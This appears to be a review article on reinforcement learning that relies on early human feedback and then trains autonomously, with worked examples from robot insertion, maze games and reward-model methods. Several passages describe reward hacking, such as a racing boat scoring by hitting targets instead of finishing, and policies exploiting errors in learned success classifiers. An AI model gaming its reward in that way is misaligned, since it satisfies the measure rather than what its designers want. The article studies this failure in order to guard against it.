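# Early human feedback, then autonomous reinforcement learning: how far human effort can be reduced

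## What is handed over, and what counts as human effort

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to earn higher scores. For many tasks nobody can write the scoring rule, so people supply the scores or examples of good behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that direct human scoring would take far too much human time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. One response is to concentrate the human work at the beginning. A person rates, compares, demonstrates or corrects behaviour for a while, the system turns that input into a reward signal or a starting policy, and training then continues with little or no human help. Researchers have built such schemes for simulated games, physical robots and language models, but they disagree about how early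 the person can stop.

### A robot arm and a USB connector

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to pick up a loose USB cable and plug it into a computer motherboard, which it learned to do in about two and a half hours of practice. The task is difficult because, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), an error of 1 mm can make a plug insertion fail consistently, and even a well-aligned plug needs enough force to overcome friction.

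Many times during each attempt, the arm's software receives a *state*, which consists of camera images and readings of the arm's own position and gripper. It then outputs an *action*, such as a small movement of the hand or a command to open the gripper. The rule that picks an action in each state is the *policy*, here a neural network. After each action, the software receives a number called the *reward*. Luo and colleagues used a simple reward that is positive (treated here as 1) when the connector is fully in the port and the gripper has let go, and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for using the gripper.

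The policy's goal is the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards in an attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes a later success worth less, so reinforcement learning favors faster attempts. The arm that Luo and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning took 6.7 seconds per insertion, while an arm trained only to imitate a comparable amount of human correction took 13.4. If an arm acts ten times a second and γ is 0.98, a success after 6.7 seconds is worth about 0.26 at the start of the attempt, and one after 13.4 seconds about 0.07.

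To choose actions, the learner estimates the *action value* Q(s,a), which is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose the connector is 2 mm to the left of the port. If moving right leads to success 20 steps later, that action is worth about 0.67. If pressing down jams the plug, so that success comes only after 100 steps, that action is worth about 0.13. The learner improves each estimate by moving it towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its estimate for the next step. A success therefore raises the value of the last action first, then the one before it, and so on.

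A robot arm that never inserts the plug has no successful attempt to learn from. When Luo and colleagues removed all demonstrations and corrections from their method, it scored 0 percent on all three tasks in the comparison.

### Why the reward is hard to program

"The plug is in" is a clear goal for a person, but it is hard for a program to check from camera pixels alone. An engineer might instead reward closeness to the port, which also gives the robot arm something to learn from before its first success. But an arm that presses the plug against the metal beside the port would collect most of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem that a denser signal is easier to learn from but more likely to reward behaviour that only tends to accompany success. The result is reward hacking, where behaviour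 scores well without being what the person wanted. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gives the example of a simulated racing boat that earned its highest score by hitting targets along the track instead of heading for the finish.

Other goals are impractical to program. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a household robot that must put things where its particular owners like them. They observe that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the task.

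Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by training a classifier to tell success from failure in images. They collected around 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure by steering the arm by hand, which took about five minutes. The classifier's accuracy was generally above 95 percent, but even a few errors can matter when a learner is searching for whatever the classifier accepts. The team sometimes gathered extra examples of states that the classifier had wrongly accepted or rejected.

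### Kinds of human input

Five kinds of input account for most of the work in this field.

| Input | What the person does at the USB bench | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Watches the arm and scores it: good, bad, or a number | A value for what the arm has just done |
| Preference comparison | Watches two short clips and picks the better one | An order, without amounts |
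| Demonstration | Steers the arm through a whole insertion | States and actions that lead to success |
| Takeover | Seizes the controls when the arm goes wrong, then lets go | Good actions from states the policy itself reached |
| Success marking | Records after each attempt whether the plug is in | One yes or no per attempt |

These forms of feedback place different demands on people. Anyone who can recognise a seated plug can mark success, but giving a demonstration requires the skill to seat one. Rating clips from 1 to 10 requires the rater to apply the same standard to every clip. Comparing clips removes that need, but each answer conveys little information, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that people scoring live always react a moment late, so a "bad" meant for one movement can be assigned to the next.

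When a person takes over from the arm, their steering is an example of what to do, and the fact that they stepped in is evidence that the arm was doing badly. *RLIF* (2023) uses that evidence by giving a negative reward to the step just before the takeover.

### From feedback to a reward model

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how a person would score behaviour. Once it exists, it can score every step without taking any human time.

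With ratings, the model is fitted by ordinary regression. If a person gives a clip 7 out of 10 and the model predicts 5.5, the loss is the squared error, (7 − 5.5)² = 2.25. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all rated clips. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) applies regression to single steps, using a network that takes in a state and an action and predicts the number the human trainer gave.

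Comparisons contain no numbers to regress on. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two hidden scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Here r(A) is the model's predicted reward summed over clip A. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The training loss is the cross-entropy. When the person clearly prefers one clip, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that clip.

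Suppose that in clip A the connector touches the edge of the port, in clip B it drifts away, and the current model scores them 1.2 and 0.2. The formula gives P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person picks B, perhaps because the contact in A was violent enough to bend a pin, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. In the second case, the slope of the loss is 0.73 for each score, in opposite directions, so a training step of size 0.5 applied directly to the scores lowers A to about 0.83 and raises B to about 0.57. The predicted probability that A is preferred falls to 0.57, and more answers of the same kind would reverse the order.

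The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed mean and spread before training on them. The formula also gives a near-certain prediction when the gap is large, but people click the wrong button at some constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps any prediction at 95 percent. If someone clicks the wrong button for two clips whose scores are 8 points apart, the cap reduces the loss from 8 to about 3.

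The formula can also take other kinds of input. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on demonstrations by treating each one as a clip preferred to random behaviour, though the feedback in their experiments was simulated.

### The handover

In the human phase of the two-phase scheme, a person gives input while the policy is still poor, and the system stores that input, fits a reward model to it, or both. After the handover, the autonomous phase begins. The policy keeps acting and updating, and its reward comes from the reward model, from a task reward such as a programmed check, or from the sum of the two. A reward model that receives no new feedback from people during this phase is called a frozen reward model.

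The handover can happen after a fixed time, once the robot passes a test of competence, or gradually. Zhang and colleagues collected ten minutes of human feedback and then trained for another ten without it. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) switch off an automated helper once the arm completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections. In the work by Luo and colleagues, the operator took over often at first and less often as the arm improved.

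What passes across at the handover also varies. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi sort human input by the part of the learner it acts on, and early input can give any of these parts a start. For the USB arm:

- the reward, when a person's examples train the success classifier;
- the policy, when the network begins by copying demonstrations;
- the value estimates, when recorded successes teach Q(s,a) which states are promising;
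- the exploration, when a takeover brings the plug to the port and the arm meets a reward it would not have found alone.

The choice of what to hand over affects which errors autonomous practice can correct. Practice with a sound reward can improve a clumsy starting policy, rough value estimates, and exploration that began in the wrong place. But if the reward is mistaken, further practice makes the arm better at the wrong thing, and no signal inside the autonomous phase reveals the mistake.

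### Counting the effort

Papers most readily report human effort as the time people spend giving feedback. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per comparison, and between half an hour and five hours in total for each experiment. The work can also be demanding. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), a single operator recorded demonstrations in virtual reality in one session and scored the work 90 for effort and 75 for mental demand. Participants who rated robot behaviour for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reported a low mental workload.

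The work of resetting the task is easier to forget. After each attempt, a person or a machine has to unplug the cable and put it back on the table. Luo and colleagues used a scripted motion for some tasks and a person for others. Automatic resets reduce this work but don't always eliminate it. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had one policy put a cube into a tray and another take it out, so that each reset the scene for the other. A person still had to step in once during their first ten-minute session. In later sessions, most of the extra human time under one of their two scheduling rules came from cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

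Somebody also has to decide whether each attempt worked. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a human operator judges whether each plug, memory module or network connector is properly seated. Liu and colleagues describe their intervention process as fully automated, but their training rewards are annotated by hand, and the points the arm retreats to when it gets stuck have to be defined in advance on the demonstration.

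Standing by also counts as human effort. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) states that current takeover systems need a skilled operator to watch the training continuously. This takes up the operator's time even if they never touch the controls. Preparation counts too, and it can be easy to miss in systems that look automatic. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, mentions the prompts, task vocabularies and templates that people write before a language model produces labels in bulk.

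The most common single measure in robot studies, the *intervention rate*, covers only a small part of human effort. It is the share of training steps during which a person is in control. If an attempt lasts 400 steps and the operator steers for 60 of them, the rate is 15 percent. Luo and colleagues compute it for each attempt and report a running average over 20 attempts. Definitions differ, so rates from different studies may not be comparable. Lin and colleagues count steps under any outside control, human or automatic, and report an average of 56 percent over five tasks. Their separate *human* intervention rate, which matches the definition here, is 0.77 percent, which would be about 46 seconds of steering in a 100-minute training run. It leaves out the time of whoever stays within reach of the override, which their system keeps as a safety measure.

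Researchers hold four main views on when human involvement should end. Zhang and colleagues favour replacing the trainer after the first ten minutes with a model that has learned to imitate the trainer's feedback. Luo and colleagues have the person take over less often as the policy succeeds more. Christiano and colleagues collect human comparisons throughout training, because they found that fresh comparisons prevent the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) have coding agents study a few minutes of human-provided successes and failures, write a program that checks for success, and use it to improve the policy without further human help.

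## Learning the reward first, then training without the trainer

A reward model can keep scoring behaviour after the trainer has left, so longer training need not take more of the trainer's time. Early feedback may also be more useful than late feedback. A beginner policy almost never reaches the goal, so it learns little from the task reward and a lot from a hint about direction. Once it succeeds regularly, the task reward provides much of that guidance without the trainer. These are the best reasons for letting the trainer leave early, and Zhang and colleagues tried to act on them directly with their GUIDE system.

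### Ten minutes with a mouse pointer

Zhang and colleagues used three simulated games. In Bowling, the agent chooses where to release the ball and how to steer it, and earns a point for each pin. In Find Treasure, it moves through a maze and sees only the parts it has explored. It gets 10 points for reaching the treasure and loses 1 for every step. Hide-and-Seek uses the same scoring, but the target is a character that moves away when the agent comes near.

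An episode in the maze lasts at most 15 seconds, and the agent makes about two decisions a second. If it misses the treasure, it scores about −30 whichever way it went, so it can't learn from the task reward which corridors are better until it first succeeds.

In GUIDE, the trainer watches the agent and hovers a mouse pointer over a rating window. The pointer's position sets a rating between −1 and 1, which the software reads each time the agent makes a decision. Older interfaces had buttons for good, neutral and bad, which distracted trainers and could not record ratings in between.

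People react late, so the software shifts each rating back in time, by one second in the two maze games and by two seconds in Bowling. Zhang and colleagues chose these delays after trying the games themselves, and applied them to every trainer. Suppose the pointer stands at 0.6 twelve seconds into an episode. The software assigns that 0.6 to the move the agent made at eleven seconds, which took it into an unexplored corridor. It then adds the rating to the task reward:

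total reward = human rating + task reward

The move carries the usual 1-point penalty, so its total is −0.4. If the trainer rates a move back into a dead end at −0.5, that move's total is −1.5. The agent can now learn to prefer the corridor before it ever reaches the treasure. The sum is an ordinary reward, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used DDPG. Adding a task reward is harder in Deep TAMER, an earlier method that treats the predicted rating as the full value of an action.

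While the trainer rates the agent, GUIDE's reward model, called the feedback simulator, learns to predict the ratings. To keep it from memorising the session, Zhang and colleagues held back one in five trajectories and stopped training the simulator when its error on them stopped falling. When the trainer leaves, the simulator's prediction replaces the rating in the sum.

The held-back trajectories come from the same session, so they test the simulator on the policy's early behaviour. As the policy improves after the handover, it can reach situations that the trainer never rated.

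### The study with 50 trainers

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the games. Each gave ten minutes of feedback per game, and the agent then trained for ten more minutes with the simulator. The baselines included two standard reinforcement learning algorithms without human input and a version of Deep TAMER adapted to these games. The baselines for the maze games also included a dense reward written by experts, which gave the agent credit for exploring while the target was out of view and for approaching it once it was visible.

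In Bowling, all methods scored about the same. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than that of plain reinforcement learning, and it reached the plain learners' level in half the training time. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the 30 percent is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If a plain learner found the treasure in half of its episodes, a 30 percent relative gain would raise its success rate to 65 percent, and a 30-point gain would raise it to 80 percent. They do use percentage points when comparing GUIDE with Deep TAMER, which it beat by up to 40 points on average across all 50 trainers.

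The study's measurements of exploration support having the trainer stop early. After two minutes of feedback, agents with human trainers uncovered the treasure maze faster than agents without them, but later in training the two groups explored at similar rates. However, this comparison included only agents trained by the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests.

Those 15 people also produced better agents overall. Zhang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 7.522 between the trainers' test ranking and their agents' performance, although the coefficient cannot exceed 1. Reading it as 0.7522 doesn't resolve the problem, because a correlation that strong among 50 people would give a p-value far below the reported 0.001. They also found that people with quicker reflexes trained better agents in Hide-and-Seek, perhaps because their ratings were matched to the right moves, in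 which case one fixed delay does not suit every trainer.

There is little evidence that the simulator itself helped. Zhang and colleagues showed its predictions on trajectories it had not seen and judged them sensible, but they did not measure how much it contributed. No agent continued from minute ten without it, so the gains in the second ten minutes may have come from the simulator, the task reward, or useful experience the trainer had already helped the agent collect.

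No trainer stayed for the full twenty minutes, so it is unclear whether leaving early hurt the agents' performance, or by how much. A simple test would be to copy each agent at minute ten and continue training one copy with the person, one with the simulator and one with the task reward alone.

### Ratings that drift

Two members of the GUIDE team, Ji and Chen (2025), later pointed out in *Pref-GUIDE* that the simulator's training data is inconsistent because trainers change their standards during a session. A trainer may reward an agent for exploring early on, then some minutes later expect it to head for the target and give the same wandering a lower score. A simulator that learns by regression then has to fit different scores to the same behaviour.

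To check this, Ji and Chen used a pretrained image network to convert each trainer's clips into numerical descriptions, then looked for similar clips. In the maze games, near-identical clips from different times in a session often had very different ratings. The pattern was weaker in Bowling, where the scene changes little. Inattention would also scatter the ratings, so these plots cannot distinguish it from a shifting standard.

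Their remedy uses the trainer's ratings only to rank clips that are close in time. The method takes ten consecutive ratings, about five seconds of feedback, and assumes that the trainer's standard doesn't change during that time. It compares every clip in the window with every other and trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the results. The trainer gives ratings as before and never sees a pair of clips.

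The table below gives invented ratings for one window of clips from Find Treasure. The agent enters a new corridor (clips 1 to 5), slows down and gets stuck in a corner (6 to 9), then turns towards the treasure (10). The last column shows how the trainer might rate the same behaviour later in the session, after becoming stricter by half a point.

| Clip | Early rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
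| 1 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| 7 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 8 | −0.35 | −0.85 |
| 9 | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Ten clips make 45 pairs. Clip 5 is rated higher than clip 8, so that pair gets the label 1. The ratings of clips 4 and 5 differ by only 0.07, which may just reflect a twitch of the rater's hand. Ji and Chen treat any difference below 5 percent of the rating range as no preference, or below 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Four pairs in this window (1 and 2, 3 and 6, 4 and 5, 8 and 9) therefore get the label 0.5. In the other 41, the higher-rated clip is labeled as preferred.

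A label of 0.5 trains the reward model to give two clips closer scores. If the model gives clip 5 a 73 percent chance of beating clip 4, its loss is 0.81. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives each clip a 50 percent chance.

The window then moves forward by one rating and the comparison repeats. Ten minutes at two ratings a second yields 1,200 ratings, which form about 10,750 different pairs. The reward model therefore gets many more training examples from the same human effort, although the pairs overlap heavily and carry less independent information than the same number of non-overlapping pairs would.

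When the trainer becomes stricter, the rating for clip 5 drops from 0.70 to 0.20. A regression model trained on both ratings minimizes squared error by predicting 0.45, which matches neither. The window method produces the same 45 labels from either set of ratings. If it compared clips from anywhere in the session, it would rank the early clip 3 (0.42) above the late clip 5 (0.20), although the trainer preferred clip 5 in both windows.

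This protects against a change in how high the trainer's ratings are overall, but not against a change in how the trainer ranks behaviors. If the trainer rates exploring above heading for the target in an early window and below it in a late one, the two windows produce contradictory labels. Ji and Chen's example, in which exploration earns praise early and criticism later, could include such changes.

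Removing either the window or the no-preference margin lowered the agents' performance. The window result is better evidence of drift than the plots, because random inattention would spoil nearby and distant comparisons alike.

### Fifty reward models and one vote

Some trainers pay less attention than others, and comparing clips within one person's ratings cannot correct for that. Ji and Chen therefore trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people in the GUIDE study and averaged the models' votes on each pair of clips. A model's vote is 1 if it scores clip A higher, 0 if it scores clip B higher, and 0.5 if the difference is within the margin. If 34 models favour A, 10 favour B and 6 are within the margin, the label is (34 + 3) / 50 = 0.74. They then trained a final reward model on these labels.

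A majority vote would turn the 0.74 into a 1 and lose the information that many models disagreed. Majority voting did worse than averaging in all three games. Training one model on everyone's pooled ratings worked well in Bowling but did worse than averaging in both maze games, where people's ratings of similar clips conflicted more.

All the human input came from the original GUIDE recordings, and the agents resumed from checkpoints saved at the handover. They then trained without people for 15 minutes in Bowling and for 50 minutes in each maze game. In the maze games the human phase thus shrank to a sixth of the total training time, from half in the original study. (Ji and Chen give the human phase in Bowling as five minutes, where Zhang and colleagues give ten.)

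For the 15 trainers who scored best on the cognitive tests, the reward models built from one person's comparisons beat GUIDE's simulator in all three games. Across all 50 trainers, the models did slightly worse than the simulator in Find Treasure, which Ji and Chen attribute to noisy ratings. Turning ratings into comparisons therefore helps only if the ratings are reasonably good.

Voting gave the best results for both groups of trainers. In both maze games, it even beat the expert-written dense reward, which Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper limit. This is the strongest result for an early exit in simulated games, since the learned reward also kept improving the policy for 50 minutes. But it relied on ratings from 50 people, with more than eight hours of feedback for each maze game, so it does not show that ten minutes from one person is enough.

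Ji and Chen also did not test a condition in which the trainer stays. They describe constant supervision as costly and ultimately unsustainable, and few people would want to hover a pointer for an hour. But a trainer who stayed for twenty minutes or came back for five minutes halfway through would have been a practical comparison.

### A robot with a learned success test

These games came with a programmed check for success. *Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy* (Yang, Mark and colleagues, 2023) instead let a robot arm practise with a learned success classifier. Its system, RoboFuME, combined several parts that later robot systems also use.

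For each new task, people recorded 50 demonstrations of doing it, 50 of undoing it, and fewer than 20 examples of failure. The team added about 1,000 relevant recordings per task from BridgeData V2, a robot dataset from another institution. Before the robot began to practise, the team used all of these recordings to train a policy that takes its task as a written instruction.

The success classifier began as MiniGPT-4, a model that answers questions about images. Another language model turned each task name into a question, so "put green cabbage into sink" became a question about whether the cabbage was in the sink. If the classifier gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", the robot received a reward. MiniGPT-4's answers were not good enough at first, so Yang and colleagues trained it further on the demonstrations and the failure examples. They labelled the last three images of each demonstration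 "yes" and all earlier images "no".

The robot then alternated between doing the task and undoing it, switching whenever the classifier detected success or after 150 steps. People still reset the scene by hand, every 15 to 25 attempts for cloth and every 30 to 35 for other objects. After 30,000 steps, or two to four hours, the results were as follows.

| Task | Imitation only | Before practice | After practice |
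|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a cube with cloth | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Folding a cloth | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Sweeping candies | 31% | 47% | 66% |
| Putting a lid on a pot | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| Moving a pot | 45% | 35% | 55% |

The average rose from about 50 to 76 percent, a gain of 26 percentage points, which Yang and colleagues describe as a relative improvement of 51 percent. The candy figures are the share of candies swept to the right place. The others are success rates over 20 trials, so one trial changes a figure by five points.

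The robot improved even though its classifier was often wrong. For cloth covering, the classifier accepted 6.3 percent of the unsuccessful images and missed 80.9 percent of the successful ones, and only 15 percent of its rewards were correct. These figures imply that about 56 of every 1,000 images showed a covered cube, and that the classifier accepted 11 of those along with 59 unsuccessful images. For cloth folding, 92 percent of the rewards were correct.

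Yang and colleagues argue that missed successes do little harm and that what matters is the low rate of false acceptances. That rate looks less reassuring when failures outnumber successes so heavily. An extra term in the training objective probably also helped by keeping the policy close to the demonstrations throughout practice. Without it, the robot's behaviour got worse over time. The frozen classifier was good enough for a policy that could not move far from the demonstrations to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

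Yang and colleagues measured these errors against a hand-programmed success check. They do not report training a real robot with that check or with a person's labels, so it is unknown how much performance was lost by using the learned classifier instead.

### The dip at the switch

Policies that learn from recordings often get worse when they first start to practise. With a robot, this makes it harder for the trainer to leave early, because an arm that starts dropping things needs someone nearby to pick them up.

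Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced one cause of the dip to the value estimates. Learning from recordings alone, called offline reinforcement learning, has a well-known problem. The learner cannot try an action that is missing from the data, so it may wrongly give that action a high value and never find out. A common remedy, conservative Q-learning, deliberately lowers the values of actions that the policy favours but the recordings don't contain. The training loss is roughly

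α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + prediction error

where α sets how strongly the learner pushes the values down. This works while the data stay fixed. But the values can end up far below any return that the robot would really get.

Suppose the policy's usual way of placing a lid is worth 0.60, but the conservative estimate is 0.10. When practice begins, the robot happens to try a clumsier grip that is worth 0.30, and the new experience raises the estimate for that grip to 0.30. The policy switches to the clumsier grip because its estimate is now higher. Performance drops until the robot has gathered enough experience to correct both estimates. In a simulated pick-and-place task, Nakamoto and colleagues saw the success rate recover while the estimated values rose to their true range.

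Their fix sets a floor under the conservative estimates. In the first term of the loss, they replace Q with the larger of Q and the return that the recorded behaviour achieved from the same state. If the recorded behaviour earned 0.45 on average, the learner stops pushing the estimate down once it reaches 0.45, so it no longer prefers the clumsy grip at 0.30. It would still prefer a grip worth 0.50 to the usual one, so the dip can shrink without disappearing. The change takes one line of code, and the method did better than earlier ones on 9 of 11 benchmark tasks. RoboFuME used this method, and in a simulated test by Yang and colleagues, the other training methods they tried either failed completely or performed very poorly.

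*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still found the dip in 24 simulated runs of a newer method. Half of the runs returned to their starting level within about 12,000 steps, and the slowest needed up to 38,000. RoboFuME's entire practice phase lasted 30,000 steps, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The dip also grew when the task changed at the switch to online training. In one simulated running problem, the calibrated method of Nakamoto and colleagues lost 2.1 percent of its performance if the task stayed the same and 17.2 percent if it was new. The 2026 paper recommends keeping the old policy available as a fallback or limiting large updates at first.

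In experiments with conservative Q-learning on four tasks, *ANCHOR* (2026) found that continuing to push values down during practice can lower the final success rate, while dropping the old recordings can cause an early collapse. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) reports that a learner can do without the recordings if practice starts with a warm-up phase, and that it then learns at least as fast as methods that keep them. According to *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the right choice depends on whether the starting policy performs better or worse than the recorded behaviour, which may explain some of the disagreement.

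More recent work suggests that value estimates learned before the handover may not be worth keeping for the practice that follows. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) started from policies learned by imitation and compared pretrained value estimates with randomly initialised ones on six simulated manipulation tasks. Pretraining brought little or no benefit, and on several tasks it slowed learning. The pretrained estimates describe the old policy's returns, but practice requires estimates for the better policy being learned.

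Dong and colleagues found that starting practice with varied experience improved performance by 26 percent on average over ordinary pretraining of the values. They trained several policies on the same demonstrations, let all of them attempt the task, and began practice with the pooled attempts. The result does not contradict Nakamoto and colleagues, who studied policies that had been trained together with their value estimates. It suggests that people who have a good imitation policy can start practice with that policy and its data, and leave the values to be learned during practice.

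### Rewarding progress

A yes-or-no classifier gives the robot nothing until it succeeds. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, used demonstrations to learn a more detailed reward. Besides imitating the demonstrations, their model predicts how many steps remain until the goal. The reward for an action is the drop in that number:

reward = predicted steps left before the action − predicted steps left after it

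If the prediction falls from 40 to 36, the robot gets a reward of 4. If it then drops the peg and the prediction jumps to 55, it gets a reward of −19. When the prediction is close to zero, the attempt counts as a success and ends. A frozen copy of the model supplies the reward and the success test while another copy practises, so people never label failures or write a reward.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this on real arms that push blocks around a table. One operator watched three or four robots for about 20 hours and stepped in only if a block fell off or the blocks had not moved around for five minutes. Each hour of robot practice therefore took 15 to 20 minutes of the operator's time. The success rate rose from about 62–63 percent to 87–88 percent.

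Autonomous practice improved the policies more than additional demonstrations did. Before practice, policies that imitated 20 percent of the available demonstrations and policies that imitated 80 percent both succeeded about 62 or 63 percent of the time, so quadrupling the human-steered demonstrations made almost no difference. Practice that added about 3 percent more episodes raised the success rate by around 25 percentage points. In a further test, two robots trained only on blocks learned to push a plastic banana, which spins if the arm pushes it in the wrong place. About eight hours of practice raised their success rate from 63 to 85 percent.

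The method needs a model already pretrained on many images. When Ghasemipour and colleagues trained the reward model from scratch, it gave little improvement with small sets of demonstrations. The method also needs a goal that is visible to the cameras. In a simulated insertion task, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was fully in, so the team added a small reward from the simulator's success check.

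*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes RECAP, a method that removes the human trainer less completely. RECAP also learns to predict the number of steps left until success, but it uses the prediction to sort recorded actions into good and bad. Suppose the model predicts 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, an advantage of 30. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, the action is labeled positive in the training data, and otherwise negative. The policy learns from both kinds of action and, when it is put to work, is instructed to act as in the positive examples.

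For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. Success rose above 90 percent after the first round, and the number of garments folded per hour rose by half over the two rounds. Assembling cardboard boxes took more human help, with 600 autonomous attempts in each round and 360 in which an operator could take over. Output fell after the first round before it doubled.

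Amin and colleagues state that their system is not fully autonomous. People decided whether each attempt had succeeded, reset the scene, and corrected the robot in the harder task. The team also retrained the progress model after every round, using data that included the new human labels. In the T-shirt experiment, the operator stopped steering at the handover, but people continued to judge the results throughout. Neither this study nor that of Ghasemipour and colleagues compared a frozen progress model with a regularly updated one on the same robot practice, so the value of the continuing labels remains unmeasured.

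### Deciding when to stop

A system that practises by itself still needs someone or something to stop its training. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success rates can peak and then fall if training continues. They suspect the policy over-optimises the learned reward, but have not established the cause.

Overfitting, as well as a faulty reward, can make performance fall during training. *Never Stop Learning* (Julian, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) adapted a grasping robot after its gripper was moved ten centimetres to the side. Further training with 400 recorded attempts raised its success rate from 43 to 91 percent. Performance rose until about 500,000 updates, then fell below that of the original policy and never recovered, because the policy had overfitted to this small, fixed set of attempts.

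Julian and colleagues could not identify the peak from the training data. They found it by testing the robot at different stages, and it varied between tasks. They recommend alternating between training on stored attempts and testing on the real robot. Each test needs a trustworthy measure of success, and a learned reward cannot provide one if the policy has already begun to exploit the reward's errors.

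## Human feedback as a guide that fades while a task reward takes over

When a task has its own trustworthy score, the agent can eventually stop relying on a model of the trainer. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, by Knox and Stone (2010), calls human feedback "informationally rich yet flawed" and task reward "poor yet flawless". In chess, for example, the task reward is zero for every move until the game ends, whereas a trainer can foresee where a blunder leads and object at once. But trainers make mistakes, get bored and settle for low standards.

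The task reward is flawless only in the sense that it defines the agent's goal. It can still misrepresent what people want, as with the racing boat that scored best by ignoring the finish line. If the reward does match what people want, the model learned from the trainer's feedback should guide the agent while the task reward is still uninformative, and then lose its influence.

### TAMER: learning from approval alone

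Knox and Stone first studied what human feedback can do without a task reward. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent uses these signals to learn a function H(s,a) that predicts the trainer's response to action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted response.

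TAMER assumes that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects, so it uses H in place of the action value Q and does not add up future rewards. If the trainer presses nothing, the agent doesn't update H, because the trainer may have looked away or left.

One of the test tasks was mountain car, in which a weak car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The agent loses 1 point per time step. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a trainer to judge single actions, so TAMER spreads each key press over several recent steps. Knox and Stone assumed the trainer's delay was equally likely to be any length from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each. The agent then uses regression to fit H to the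 weighted mix of those steps.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and the agents learned quickly, clearing about 66 lines on average in their third game. The most comparable published method cleared 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that search directly for good policies eventually cleared over 300,000 lines, but they needed thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further.

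In mountain car, TAMER agents trained by 19 people beat a well-tuned autonomous learner for the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. With more episodes, many autonomous learners overtook the TAMER agents.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), reports that agents trained with Deep TAMER, the neural-network version of TAMER, outperformed their trainers. But a TAMER agent can improve only in ways that its trainer notices and rewards.

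### Eight ways to combine the two signals

To get past this plateau, Knox and Stone helped an agent learn from the task reward by using models that people had already trained. The trainers gave no further feedback, so H stayed fixed. The agent learned with SARSA(λ), a standard method that estimates action values from experience.

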